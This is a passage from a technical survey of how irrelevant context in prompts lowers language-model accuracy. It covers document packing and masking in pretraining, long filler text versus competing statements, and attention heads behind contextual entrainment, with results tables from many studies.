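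A model's own uncertainty was a slightly better predictor of how much its results changed. Results tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without context (a correlation of 0.21), though this did not predict the direction of the change. Ambiguous wording, as judged by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction.

Even ten tokens of invented words changed some answers. Longer contexts generally had larger effects, and they affected different questions. For gpt-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 tokens and those caused by 10,000 was only 0.08. Random web pages, random real tokens and earlier exam questions with their answers also caused instability in gpt-5.4. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS, perhaps because they look most like the task.

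### More reasoning and the floor effect

Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step reduced its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 points to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, WTD fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, presumably because working through steps does little to recover a forgotten fact. A low level of reasoning in gpt-5.4 removed most of the difference between it and gpt-5.5. Raising the level from medium to high did not reduce WTD further for either model. On another benchmark, NoisyBench, longer reasoning was associated with worse results. At the high setting, gpt-5.4 rarely made calculation errors, but it still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

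Low scores on the two measures can also come from a floor effect, in which accuracy is already too low to fall much. The WTD of gpt-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam was 5.4 points, but its clean accuracy was 3.8%, equivalent to 19 fully solved questions out of 500. The worst tenth contains 50 questions, so even if the invented words had made every correct answer wrong, WTD could not have exceeded 19/50, or 38 points. The INS of 2.4 points for gpt-5.5 on SimpleQA is better evidence of robustness, because the model's accuracy was 50.0% and could have risen or fallen a lot.

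### Where in training the sensitivity arises

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which this instability appears. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions saved during training. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict text from web pages, papers and code. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

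This test used 500 questions from the original MMLU, which has four options per question, and only 1,000 tokens of context. The researchers made each reply begin with "Correct Answer:" and recorded the probability the model gave to the right letter. This method involves no sampling and needs no noise correction, but it means the figures can't be compared with those above.

INS and WTD grew gradually during pretraining as the model's scores improved. They rose sharply early in midtraining and then settled at lower values. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the model's score without context but made the model much less stable. Preference training raised both its score and its instability. Two other model families show a similar difference between the base model and the tuned version. The score in the table is the average probability of the right option without context, in percent. The other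 columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Score | Change in score | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tuned | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, tuned | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

These comparisons are observational. Data, format and training method all change between stages, so the comparisons cannot show which one makes a model less stable. The prompts also differed, because base models have no chat format of their own and the researchers gave some of them a generic one.

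The scoring method may explain part of the rise. If a base model's probability for the right option falls from 55% to 45% and its preferred answer switches, that counts as a change of 10 points. If tuning has made the model more confident, the same switch might take the probability from 95% to 5%, a change of 90 points. INS would then rise even if the model switched answers no more often.

An Olmo 3 version from partway through pretraining shows another limit of this method. It scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give, but its INS was already 5.0 points. The context is unlikely to have disrupted knowledge that the model could not yet use on this test, so it probably shifted the model's preference for one letter over another. INS was 6.5 after midtraining the same version on questions and answers, and 5.2 after midtraining it on maths and code. The final data mixture gave both the highest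 score and the highest INS, 6.9.

### Training windows that join unrelated documents

Most language models are exposed to unrelated text during pretraining, before anyone puts it in a prompt. Developers train the model on windows of fixed length, and most documents are shorter than a window. Padding the rest of the window with blanks would waste computing power, so developers join several documents together, which is called packing. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that *Moby-Dick* fills 35 windows of 8,192 tokens. The median document in one web corpus it mentions has only 244 tokens, so a window could hold more than 30 documents of that length.

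*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how the developers of Gopher, a DeepMind model, cut a stretch out of each document, joined ten such stretches, and split the result into windows of 2,048 tokens. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a way to fill windows without cutting documents unnecessarily, but each window may still contain unrelated documents.

A special token usually marks the end of each document. Under the ordinary rule, causal masking, each token can nevertheless attend to every earlier token in the window, including those on the other side of the marker. A recipe may thus come after a court judgment, and the model has to learn that the judgment is no help in predicting the recipe. The alternative is intra-document masking. Before the network turns its attention scores into weights, it sets the scores for all other documents to minus infinity, which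 gives them a weight of zero, as *SkyLadder* (2025) explains. If a window contains the documents $D_1$ to $D_K$, its probability is then

$$p(\text{window})=p(D_1)\times p(D_2)\times\cdots\times p(D_K)$$

where the model predicts each document as if it stood alone.

Letting a model attend across joined documents during training may help it learn to ignore irrelevant context. Predictors of coin flips learn to discount an unrelated history only if their training data includes such histories, and joined documents supply them in huge numbers. Masking attention between documents may therefore remove useful training examples. But the model might learn only to ignore whatever comes before an end-of-document marker, and irrelevant text in a user's prompt has no such marker between it and the question.

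### Masking between documents

In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared the two rules directly. They trained four versions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens. Three versions used ordinary causal masking and differed in which documents shared a window, and the fourth used intra-document masking. The table gives results for windows of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits per token, so lower is better. The other columns show the percentage of factual questions answered correctly without supporting documents, and the accuracy of classifying texts from examples in the prompt.

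| Documents in each training window | Perplexity | Factual questions | Classification from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.07 | 8.0 | 62.4 |
| Random, from the same source | 8.85 | 7.9 | 66.0 |
| Similar in wording | 8.29 | 8.2 | 69.5 |
| Masked from each other | 8.08 | 11.0 | 71.2 |

Masking reduced bits per token relative to random packing, with gains ranging from 0.06 on scientific papers to 0.58 on computer code. The perplexity test somewhat favours the masked model, because the test presents each document on its own, as masked training does. The gains on the other two tasks are harder to explain this way, since those prompts contain many separate examples.

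Masking also seems to have reduced distraction. In one test, only one of the 30 documents in the prompt contained the answer. The masked model and the model trained on similar documents tended to do better than the other two when that document was near the beginning or the middle. Zhao and colleagues also put an unrelated 256-token document before another document and measured how much attention each model gave it. Models trained with open attention still gave it 45–52% of their attention on average at the 256th token of the second document. When a line break replaced the usual marker between the documents, the masked model gave the unrelated text the smallest share.

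Attention shares are an imperfect measure of distraction. Transformers often direct spare attention to the first token of the input, regardless of what it is. Here that token belonged to the unrelated document, so the document could receive a large share without affecting the prediction.

Replacing the marker with a line break also tests the argument for open attention. This raised perplexity on the second document by 14.6% for the model trained on random documents, but lowered it by 0.7% for the masked model. The first model had evidently learned to rely on the marker as a signal to disregard earlier text. In a later experiment with much longer windows and open attention, *From 128K to 4M* (2025) reports that training without markers lowered the score on RULER, a test of long inputs, from 80.17 to 79.15.

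Most later comparisons also find that masking helps, but only slightly. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean language model, gives average scores of 44.48% with masking and 43.38% without. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), masking raised the average on tasks with long inputs from 53.6 to 54.6. All of that gain came from one task, sorting passages by relevance, where the score rose from 20.4 to 29.4. The average of the other five tasks fell from 60.2 to 59.7. Sorting passages is the task that most directly requires a model to separate relevant text from irrelevant text, so the result fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation, but it is weaker evidence that masking helps in general.

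Open attention can be better if the documents in a window are related. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) confirms that masking helps on ordinary data, but reports that open attention helps a lot on related documents when training repeats them several times. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models further on Wikipedia articles, then asked them questions that required recalling facts from more than one article from memory. For Gemma 2 2B, putting two articles listed for the same question in each window raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.7%.

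With masking, accuracy was 61.2% in the same set-up. When the researchers doubled the number of windows in each training step, accuracy was 60.3%, almost the same as the 60.1% for training on articles separately. They conclude that the benefit of packing depends on attention between articles, though half of the benefit remained with masking in the first comparison. With ten articles packed into each window, the model got the contents wrong for 47.4% of the articles whose titles it recalled correctly, compared with 11.1% with two articles and 15.5% with one.

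Masking used to cause a large slowdown. Zhao and colleagues measured a slowdown of 52% with a standard implementation but only 4% with a more efficient one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model trained with masking on windows of about 16,000 tokens. The developers of Olmo 3 joined and split documents in the usual way during pretraining and midtraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they used masking to prevent distraction in a later stage, which extended the window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

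Packing is only one possible cause of Olmo 3's growing instability during pretraining, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare versions of the model trained with and without masking. Their invented words also changed answers in models from several companies, which may have packed their training documents in different ways.

### BERT's next-sentence training

BERT, an early transformer, was explicitly trained to judge whether two pieces of text belong together. It trained simultaneously on filling in missing words and on next-sentence prediction, in which it classified whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text or came from somewhere else.

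*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* tested the large version of BERT in 2020 on fill-in questions such as a person's place of birth. The irrelevant context was a Wikipedia passage about a different subject, with a different answer of the same kind. Average accuracy fell only from 30.5% to 30.0% when the prompt marked the passage and the question as separate segments, as in BERT's training. Simply joining the two lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

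BERT's next-sentence prediction may have determined how much it relied on a passage. The prediction was fairly accurate. BERT classed only 10–14% of the irrelevant passages as belonging with the question, compared with 89–93% of passages that a search system had retrieved for it. The more probable BERT rated it that a passage belonged, the more that passage changed its answers. RoBERTa, a similar model trained without the next-sentence task, was more vulnerable to irrelevant passages, and marking the boundary between passage and question helped it much less. But RoBERTa also had no equivalent of BERT's segment labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the next-sentence task.

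Screening passages with BERT gave little protection against text that was on topic but wrong. When another language model wrote passages to go with the questions, BERT accepted at least 95% of them. Many contained errors, and average accuracy fell to 29.0%, lower than with the irrelevant passages.

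## Long filler text and the dispute over length

When a long irrelevant context lowers a model's accuracy, the cause could be its length or its content. A longer prompt puts more tokens between the evidence and other parts of the input, and it uses positions that were rarer in training. It usually also contains more text that a model could mistake for evidence. If length is the cause, shortening prompts or improving how models handle long ones should help, but if content is the cause, removing a few misleading passages would help more than removing thousands of harmless words.

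Early tests could not show whether length or irrelevant text lowered accuracy, because they increased both at once. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) asked true-or-false questions that each depended on two facts, such as which room a person is in and what that room's floor is made of. They surrounded the facts with irrelevant text. As the prompt grew from about 250 tokens to 3,000, the average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%. The amount of irrelevant text grew with the length, and in the main test the distance between the two facts grew as well.

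Levy and colleagues also padded prompts with copies of the relevant paragraphs, which added length but no irrelevant text. Accuracy still fell, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant padding. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, extracts from books mostly reduced accuracy more than paragraphs from similar questions did.

Hong, Troynikov and Huber (*Context Rot*, 2025) reported that 18 models performed worse as their input grew longer. Their employer, Chroma, sells software for finding relevant text. In their most realistic test, models answered questions about a user's past chats, and did better with the relevant extracts (about 300 tokens) than with the full history (about 113,000). But the full history also contained misleadingly similar remarks, and the models had to find the relevant ones first. In another test, shuffling the filler's sentences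 improved performance even though length and topic stayed the same, so something other than length must matter too.

Comparing documents of different natural lengths does not separate the two causes either. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, found that the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B dropped from about 0.55 to 0.3 once documents filled 40–50% of its context window. But the documents and questions changed along with the length, so the longer examples may simply have been harder.

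### Essays, blank space and hidden text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove content as a factor. They split each problem into evidence and a question and inserted filler between them. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval (a set of programming tasks), and from a simple exercise in adding three of 50 listed numbers. They used three kinds of filler:

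- essays by the investor Paul Graham
- whitespace, which carries almost no information
- masked tokens, which keep their places in the sequence but get no attention, so that the model reads only the evidence and the question, with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between them

With the essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2 points lower than with short prompts. Whitespace generally lowered accuracy less than the essays did, but it still lowered Llama's by 48 points on the addition task and Mistral-7B's by 30 points on GSM8K. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the evidence was right next to the question and the whitespace came before both, so the distance between evidence and question could not explain all of the loss.

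The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in points, with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, change | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone hurts performance, even when nothing distracts the model and it can find all the evidence. Larger commercial models mostly lost less performance. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its reported results for two other tasks are identical, so its figures may contain a copying error.

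Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then put only the recited text and the question into a new prompt. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler, so some of the gain came from something other than shortening. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on a harder test that required finding the evidence among many documents. The method works only if the model can find the evidence. Its success also doesn't show that length caused the errors, because the new prompt removes the essays' content along with their length.

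### Competing statements at equal length

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for tasks that only require a model to look something up. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. Liu compared a short prompt with three longer ones of equal length with the evidence in the same place. The loss is the difference in log loss, in nats, between the short prompt and a longer one. The table gives median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at about 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral filler.

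| Condition | Text around the evidence | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Short | none | 0 |
| Neutral | random numbers | 0.004 |
| Masked | the same numbers, hidden from attention | 1.20 |
| Competing | statements giving secret codes for random nouns | 4.76 |

A loss of 4.76 nats means the probability of the right code fell by a factor of about 117. Accuracy was 96–100% with neutral filler, including random words and a repeated sentence, but 11–21% with competing statements at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the four other models also lost almost nothing to neutral filler at up to 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

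However, the competing statements were often conflicting context rather than irrelevant context. Liu drew their nouns from a list of only 51, so some statements gave a different code for the river itself. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained such statements, with an average of 50.5 at 32,768 tokens.

Even an ideal predictor would lose accuracy here. If nothing marks one of the statements about the river as correct, the best prediction with k rivals gives each code a probability of 1/(k + 1), for a loss of ln(k + 1) nats. The table compares this loss with Qwen2.5-1.5B's average loss at 2,048 tokens.

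| Rival codes for the river | Unavoidable loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

The model could have done better, but about half of its loss was unavoidable. With 50 rivals, the unavoidable loss is about 3.9 nats, which is most of the 4.76 nats that Liu observed at the longest setting. The fall in accuracy to 11–21% is therefore weak support for conclusions about irrelevant text, even text in the same format as the evidence.

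In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with no rival, the five models lost only 0.02 to 0.34 nats and were 97–100% accurate. Liu's data cannot show whether resemblance alone does more harm at greater lengths, but *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) suggests that it can. Every prompt in that test had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. Records in the same format as the evidence caused the largest drop in every model, although their names had little in common with the name in the question. Records with very similar names barely affected the two strongest models, which scored 100% and 98.3%.

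### How rivals take attention from the evidence

Liu's explanation starts from the softmax step in attention. If the evidence has score $s^*$ and every other token j has score $s_j$, the evidence receives a share of attention equal to

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_{j\neq *}e^{s_j}}$$

The attention shares always add up to one, so when one token gets more, it leaves less for the others. Each share is proportional to the exponential of the token's score, so a few high-scoring tokens can outweigh thousands of low-scoring ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that the evidence is one token with a score of 12, a rival is one token with a score of 11, and each filler token scores 0.

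| Other tokens in the context | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler | 99% |
| 32,000 filler | 84% |
| 32,000 filler and 1 rival | 64% |
| 32,000 filler and 5 rivals | 33% |
| 32,000 filler and 50 rivals | 5% |

Length has some effect even in this example, but five rivals do far more damage than 32,000 filler tokens.

Liu measured the real share in the eight attention heads per model that attend most strongly to the evidence in short prompts. Across 126,473 trials on contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35–58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2–8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35% and then rose steeply. Once the share was known, the number of rivals added almost nothing to the prediction.

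The comparison with length is somewhat uneven, because how much a variable explains depends on how widely it varies. Length varied only fourfold in this analysis, while the content ranged from harmless to contradictory. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, however, the attention share still explained about a third of the variance for two models, while length explained 2–3%. In contexts without rivals, the attention share explained only 2–10%, so it is worse at predicting the small losses that irrelevant text causes by itself. Liu did not alter the attention share directly, so cannot show that it causes the loss.

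Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured attention scores for hard negatives. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of their tokens added about 340 times as much to the denominator as a token of a repeated filler sentence. If hard negatives make up 10% of the distracting text, they account for 97% of the competition:

$$\frac{0.1\times 340}{0.1\times 340+0.9\times 1}\approx 0.97$$

This explains why a little misleading text can cause much of the possible drop in performance. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, replacing the first 10% of the filler with hard negatives caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total performance drop on one set of questions. Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening the softmax when running the model, which in theory directs more attention to the evidence, but accuracy fell, probably because the rest of the network had learned to work with the ordinary setting.

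### Whether hidden filler is a fair test of length

Du and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from masking, since a model can't be distracted by tokens it can't attend to. But masking also makes the input unlike ordinary text, because position numbers jump by thousands from one unmasked token to the next. Such gaps probably never occurred in training.

Liu tested whether length was responsible by comparing masked filler with the same filler left visible. At 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while visible filler did not lower it. If length were responsible, both should have done harm. The size of the effect depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Du and colleagues' results show the same pattern for programming. Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and 19.4 with visible whitespace, although masking removes the last source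 of distraction and so should not have made the model worse.

Masking may therefore exaggerate the effect of length, but Liu's objection does not refute the whitespace results, because Liu also found that whitespace lowered accuracy on MMLU questions with 4,096 tokens of padding. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace had no such effect. Thousands of consecutive spaces are presumably rare in training data, so whitespace may be disruptive because it is unusual. The same could be true of Levy and colleagues' repeated paragraphs.

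Liu's result is also narrow in scope. The retrieval experiments use one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Du and colleagues' tasks require calculation or programming. Length could hurt performance on these tasks even if it does not affect looking up a code, because a small loss at each step would add up over a long solution. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) also reports that models wrote up to 74% less reasoning in unfamiliar contexts such as long irrelevant input, a reduction that would not affect a simple lookup.

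Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to the missing test for stronger models. They added 10,000 tokens of invented words, which hardly changed gpt-5.5's average accuracy but lowered some other models' accuracy by several points. This arrangement was easier than Du and colleagues' because the added text came before the whole question and did not separate the question from its evidence.

### Holding one factor fixed

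Several studies from 2026 keep length constant and change the content. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a passage with the answer and 19 hard negatives. One of the models, Phi-2, got 24.5% of answers exactly right, down from 52.5% with the evidence alone. Replacing 15 of the hard negatives with less similar passages of the same length raised its score to 30.5%. The remaining loss could be due to length, but it could also come from the four hard negatives that were left, since Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few are enough to cause much of the drop in accuracy.

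The content of the filler also affects larger models. *MUDDLE* (2026) reports that random documents had almost no effect on gpt-5-mini's accuracy, while documents of equal length on the same topic as the question lowered it slightly more. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) measured how much accuracy fell when the target moved from the end of the prompt to the middle. With news and encyclopedia text as filler, at 64,000 tokens, accuracy changed by at most 4 points for three of five models but fell by 30 for a Qwen model. When the filler was unanswered questions of the same kind, the five models lost between 22 and 94 points.

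Other experiments change the length and try to keep the amount of competing text constant. Gao and colleagues started with two prompts of 131,000 tokens, one with 80% hard negatives and 20% random passages, and the other the reverse. They shortened the first by removing only hard negatives and the second by removing only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both as they were shortened to 47,000 tokens. It rose more with the first prompt only when that prompt's hard negatives were almost gone.

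This result is hard to explain by competition alone. The second prompt kept the same 26,000 tokens of hard negatives, which, by the softmax formula, should have taken nearly all the competing attention. Removing random passages should therefore have helped very little, unless they attract much more attention than the repeated sentence Gao and colleagues used to measure the ratio of 340. This is probably the best evidence for an effect of length among results that don't rely on masking or whitespace.

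*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports a much smaller effect of length. Models had to process many items at once, for example to count the positive reviews in a batch. All sixteen models solved fewer than 20% of the tasks with 2,000 items. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item made little difference, although it raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326. The success rate had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the prompt. Among prompts with the same number of items, it had no significant correlation with length. However, extra items add work rather than irrelevant context, and the test with added sentences left out the most expensive models.

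Filler also lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) lengthened prompts from 256 to 2,048 tokens with passages from the same dataset. The accuracy of gpt-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where answers combine two passages, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where one passage is enough. They suggest that a model has to pick out the evidence at every step, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. A model that succeeds 80% of the time with one passage would succeed 64% of the time with two. Because the filler resembled the evidence, the experiment does not show whether length or similarity made each step harder.

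Recent models seem less sensitive to length. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested two models on questions about large networks of facts. As length increased from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, though an 11-point drop is too large to dismiss. The type of distractor had no clear effect either.

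In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortened prompts from BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in the text of books, while keeping every fact. Cutting the prompts to a quarter of their length raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 10.4, but made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 already scored 93% and had little room to improve, but Opus scored 73%, so irrelevant text apparently wasn't holding it back. When Arjmandi instead cut out the middle of each prompt without checking for facts, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%, so losing evidence hurt the strongest models in this test much more than keeping filler did.

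## What an irrelevant sentence does inside the network

For a short prompt, researchers can follow a model's internal calculations as well as its output. When "Computers are useful." comes before "The capital of Germany is", the raw score of "Berlin" falls by 1.1, although the added sentence is not about Germany and contains no other city's name. The model also becomes more likely to output words from the added sentence. These two changes seem to have different causes, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

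### How much each part of the network adds to an answer

The model turns each token's raw score, or logit $\ell_t$, into a probability with the softmax formula:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Suppose "Berlin" starts with a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If its logit falls by 1.1 and the others stay the same, its odds shrink by a factor of $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, and its probability drops to 0.57. Its probability can also fall while its logit stays the same, if other logits rise. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the probability of "Berlin" depends only on the differences between its logit and the others.

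A transformer builds up its logits by addition. It keeps a vector for each token, known as the residual stream, which starts as a fixed code for the token. In each layer, every attention head adds a vector based on earlier positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adds another, based only on the position itself. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position, here the word "is", and compares it with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the resulting lead of an answer y over another answer y′ as

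$$\ell_y-\ell_{y'}=\frac{1}{\rho}\left(w\cdot e+\sum_i w\cdot a_i+\sum_l w\cdot m_l\right)$$

Here e is the starting vector, $a_i$ is the vector that head i added, $m_l$ is the vector that the MLP in layer l added, and ρ is the rescaling factor. The direction w separates the two answers. Each term is one component's direct contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the lead.

Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, researchers can also calculate how much of its contribution came from "Germany" and how much from "Computers". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls this direct logit attribution by source token. The method attributes the whole effect to the last component that added something, even if that component only passed on an earlier one's result. To find out what causes a change, researchers have to alter a component and see whether the output changes.

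### Words from the context become more likely

*Llama See, Llama Do* introduced the term contextual entrainment for models' tendency to give a token a higher logit if it has already appeared in the context, whether or not it is relevant. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple facts. Before each query, they put a fact of the same kind about something else, a fact of a different kind, or a single random word. In all three cases, the tokens from the context became more likely. Their probabilities were typically between 0.00001 and 0.001 without the context, and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 with it.

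Entrainment, unlike the copying done by induction heads, does not require a repeated cue. An induction head raises the probability of "Shah" after "Priya" if "Priya Shah" appeared earlier in the text. Entrainment makes even a random word from the context, such as "Promotion", more likely after a question about the colour of mangoes. The meaning of the context still affects the size of the increase. When the query was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia".

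Some entrainment probably improves prediction, because a word that has appeared once in an ordinary document is more likely than usual to appear again.

### Finding the heads responsible

To find the heads that cause entrainment, the researchers gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch:

1. They made the switches random, with an adjustable probability of being off, so that gradient descent could tune them.
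2. They adjusted these probabilities to increase the lead of the correct token over the distracting one, with a penalty for each head switched off.
3. They kept the setting that gave the largest effect with the fewest heads, and tested it on facts that the search had not used.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows the average effect of switching them off.

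| Measure | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed nearly all of the increase in the distracting token's logit. Accuracy on tasks such as correcting spelling from examples fell by only 0.2 to 3 points. Entrainment was strong in this test, but the correct token still ranked first in all four conditions.

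Turning off the heads the search selected also did more than undo the effect of the context. The correct token's lead was 10.8 without context and 7.7 with it, but 13.2 with context once the heads were off. The search rewards any increase in this lead, so some of the heads it selects may do something other than copy from the context.

### Heads shared across relations

The same search selected between 30 and 110 heads for other relations, such as a country's currency or a company's headquarters, and the sets differed. *Llama See, Llama Do* concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. If so, a defence would need a separate set of heads for each kind of question.

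Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap. They selected a set of 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 19 relations, and a set of 80 for a mixture of all 19. Of the heads in the mixture's set, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. The mixture's set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

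Switching off the mixed set of heads raised the correct answer's lead by 1.46 times the amount the distractor had reduced it, compared with 1.40 times for sets chosen for the relation being tested and 0.08 times for heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected. Switching off the mixed set also did less harm to the model's answers on questions without a distractor. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation tends to find heads that the model needs to answer such questions, while a search on many relations tends to find heads that copy from the context. These figures cover only the 76% of test cases in which the distractor had reduced the lead by at least 0.5.

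Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes after it has appeared in the context. In six models, they identified shared attention heads, defined as those their search selected for at least half of 16 relations. Switching off these heads, 2–4% of the total, cut the average increase in log-probability per token from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

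A true statement about another subject lowered the models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off the shared heads removed almost half of the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. When there was no context, switching them off lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and by 8.7 points for the base version of Gemma-2-9B. Training models to follow instructions helped more in some cases. In a larger set of questions, a statement about another subject lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version.

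Preserving accuracy on clean input is harder in more demanding tasks. *EXCISE* (2026) trained head masks for five models on medical exam questions that included a distracting sentence. The search produced up to 130 candidate masks per model, but only OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had one that kept accuracy on clean questions within 2 points of the original.

### Entrainment and model size

Larger models resist some kinds of entrainment better and others worse. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much each kind of context raised the logit of a word it contained. The last column comes from power laws the researchers fitted to all seven models.

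| Text before the query | Smallest model | Largest model | Change per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the query | 9.69 | 2.30 | −20% |
| True statement of the same kind about something else | 7.06 | 3.90 | −9% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 3.02 | 4.61 | +7% |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +16% |

Six Pythia models showed the same trends. One proposed explanation is that larger models are better both at repeating patterns from the context and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the ability to repeat patterns affects the result.

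Larger models are not necessarily more likely to answer with an irrelevant word, because their logits for correct answers also rise with size. With an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, the correct answer's logit was 3.3 higher than the distracting word's in the smallest Cerebras model and 6.0 higher in the largest. The increase in entrainment from irrelevant sentences had also levelled off by 2.7 billion parameters, where it was 4.67.

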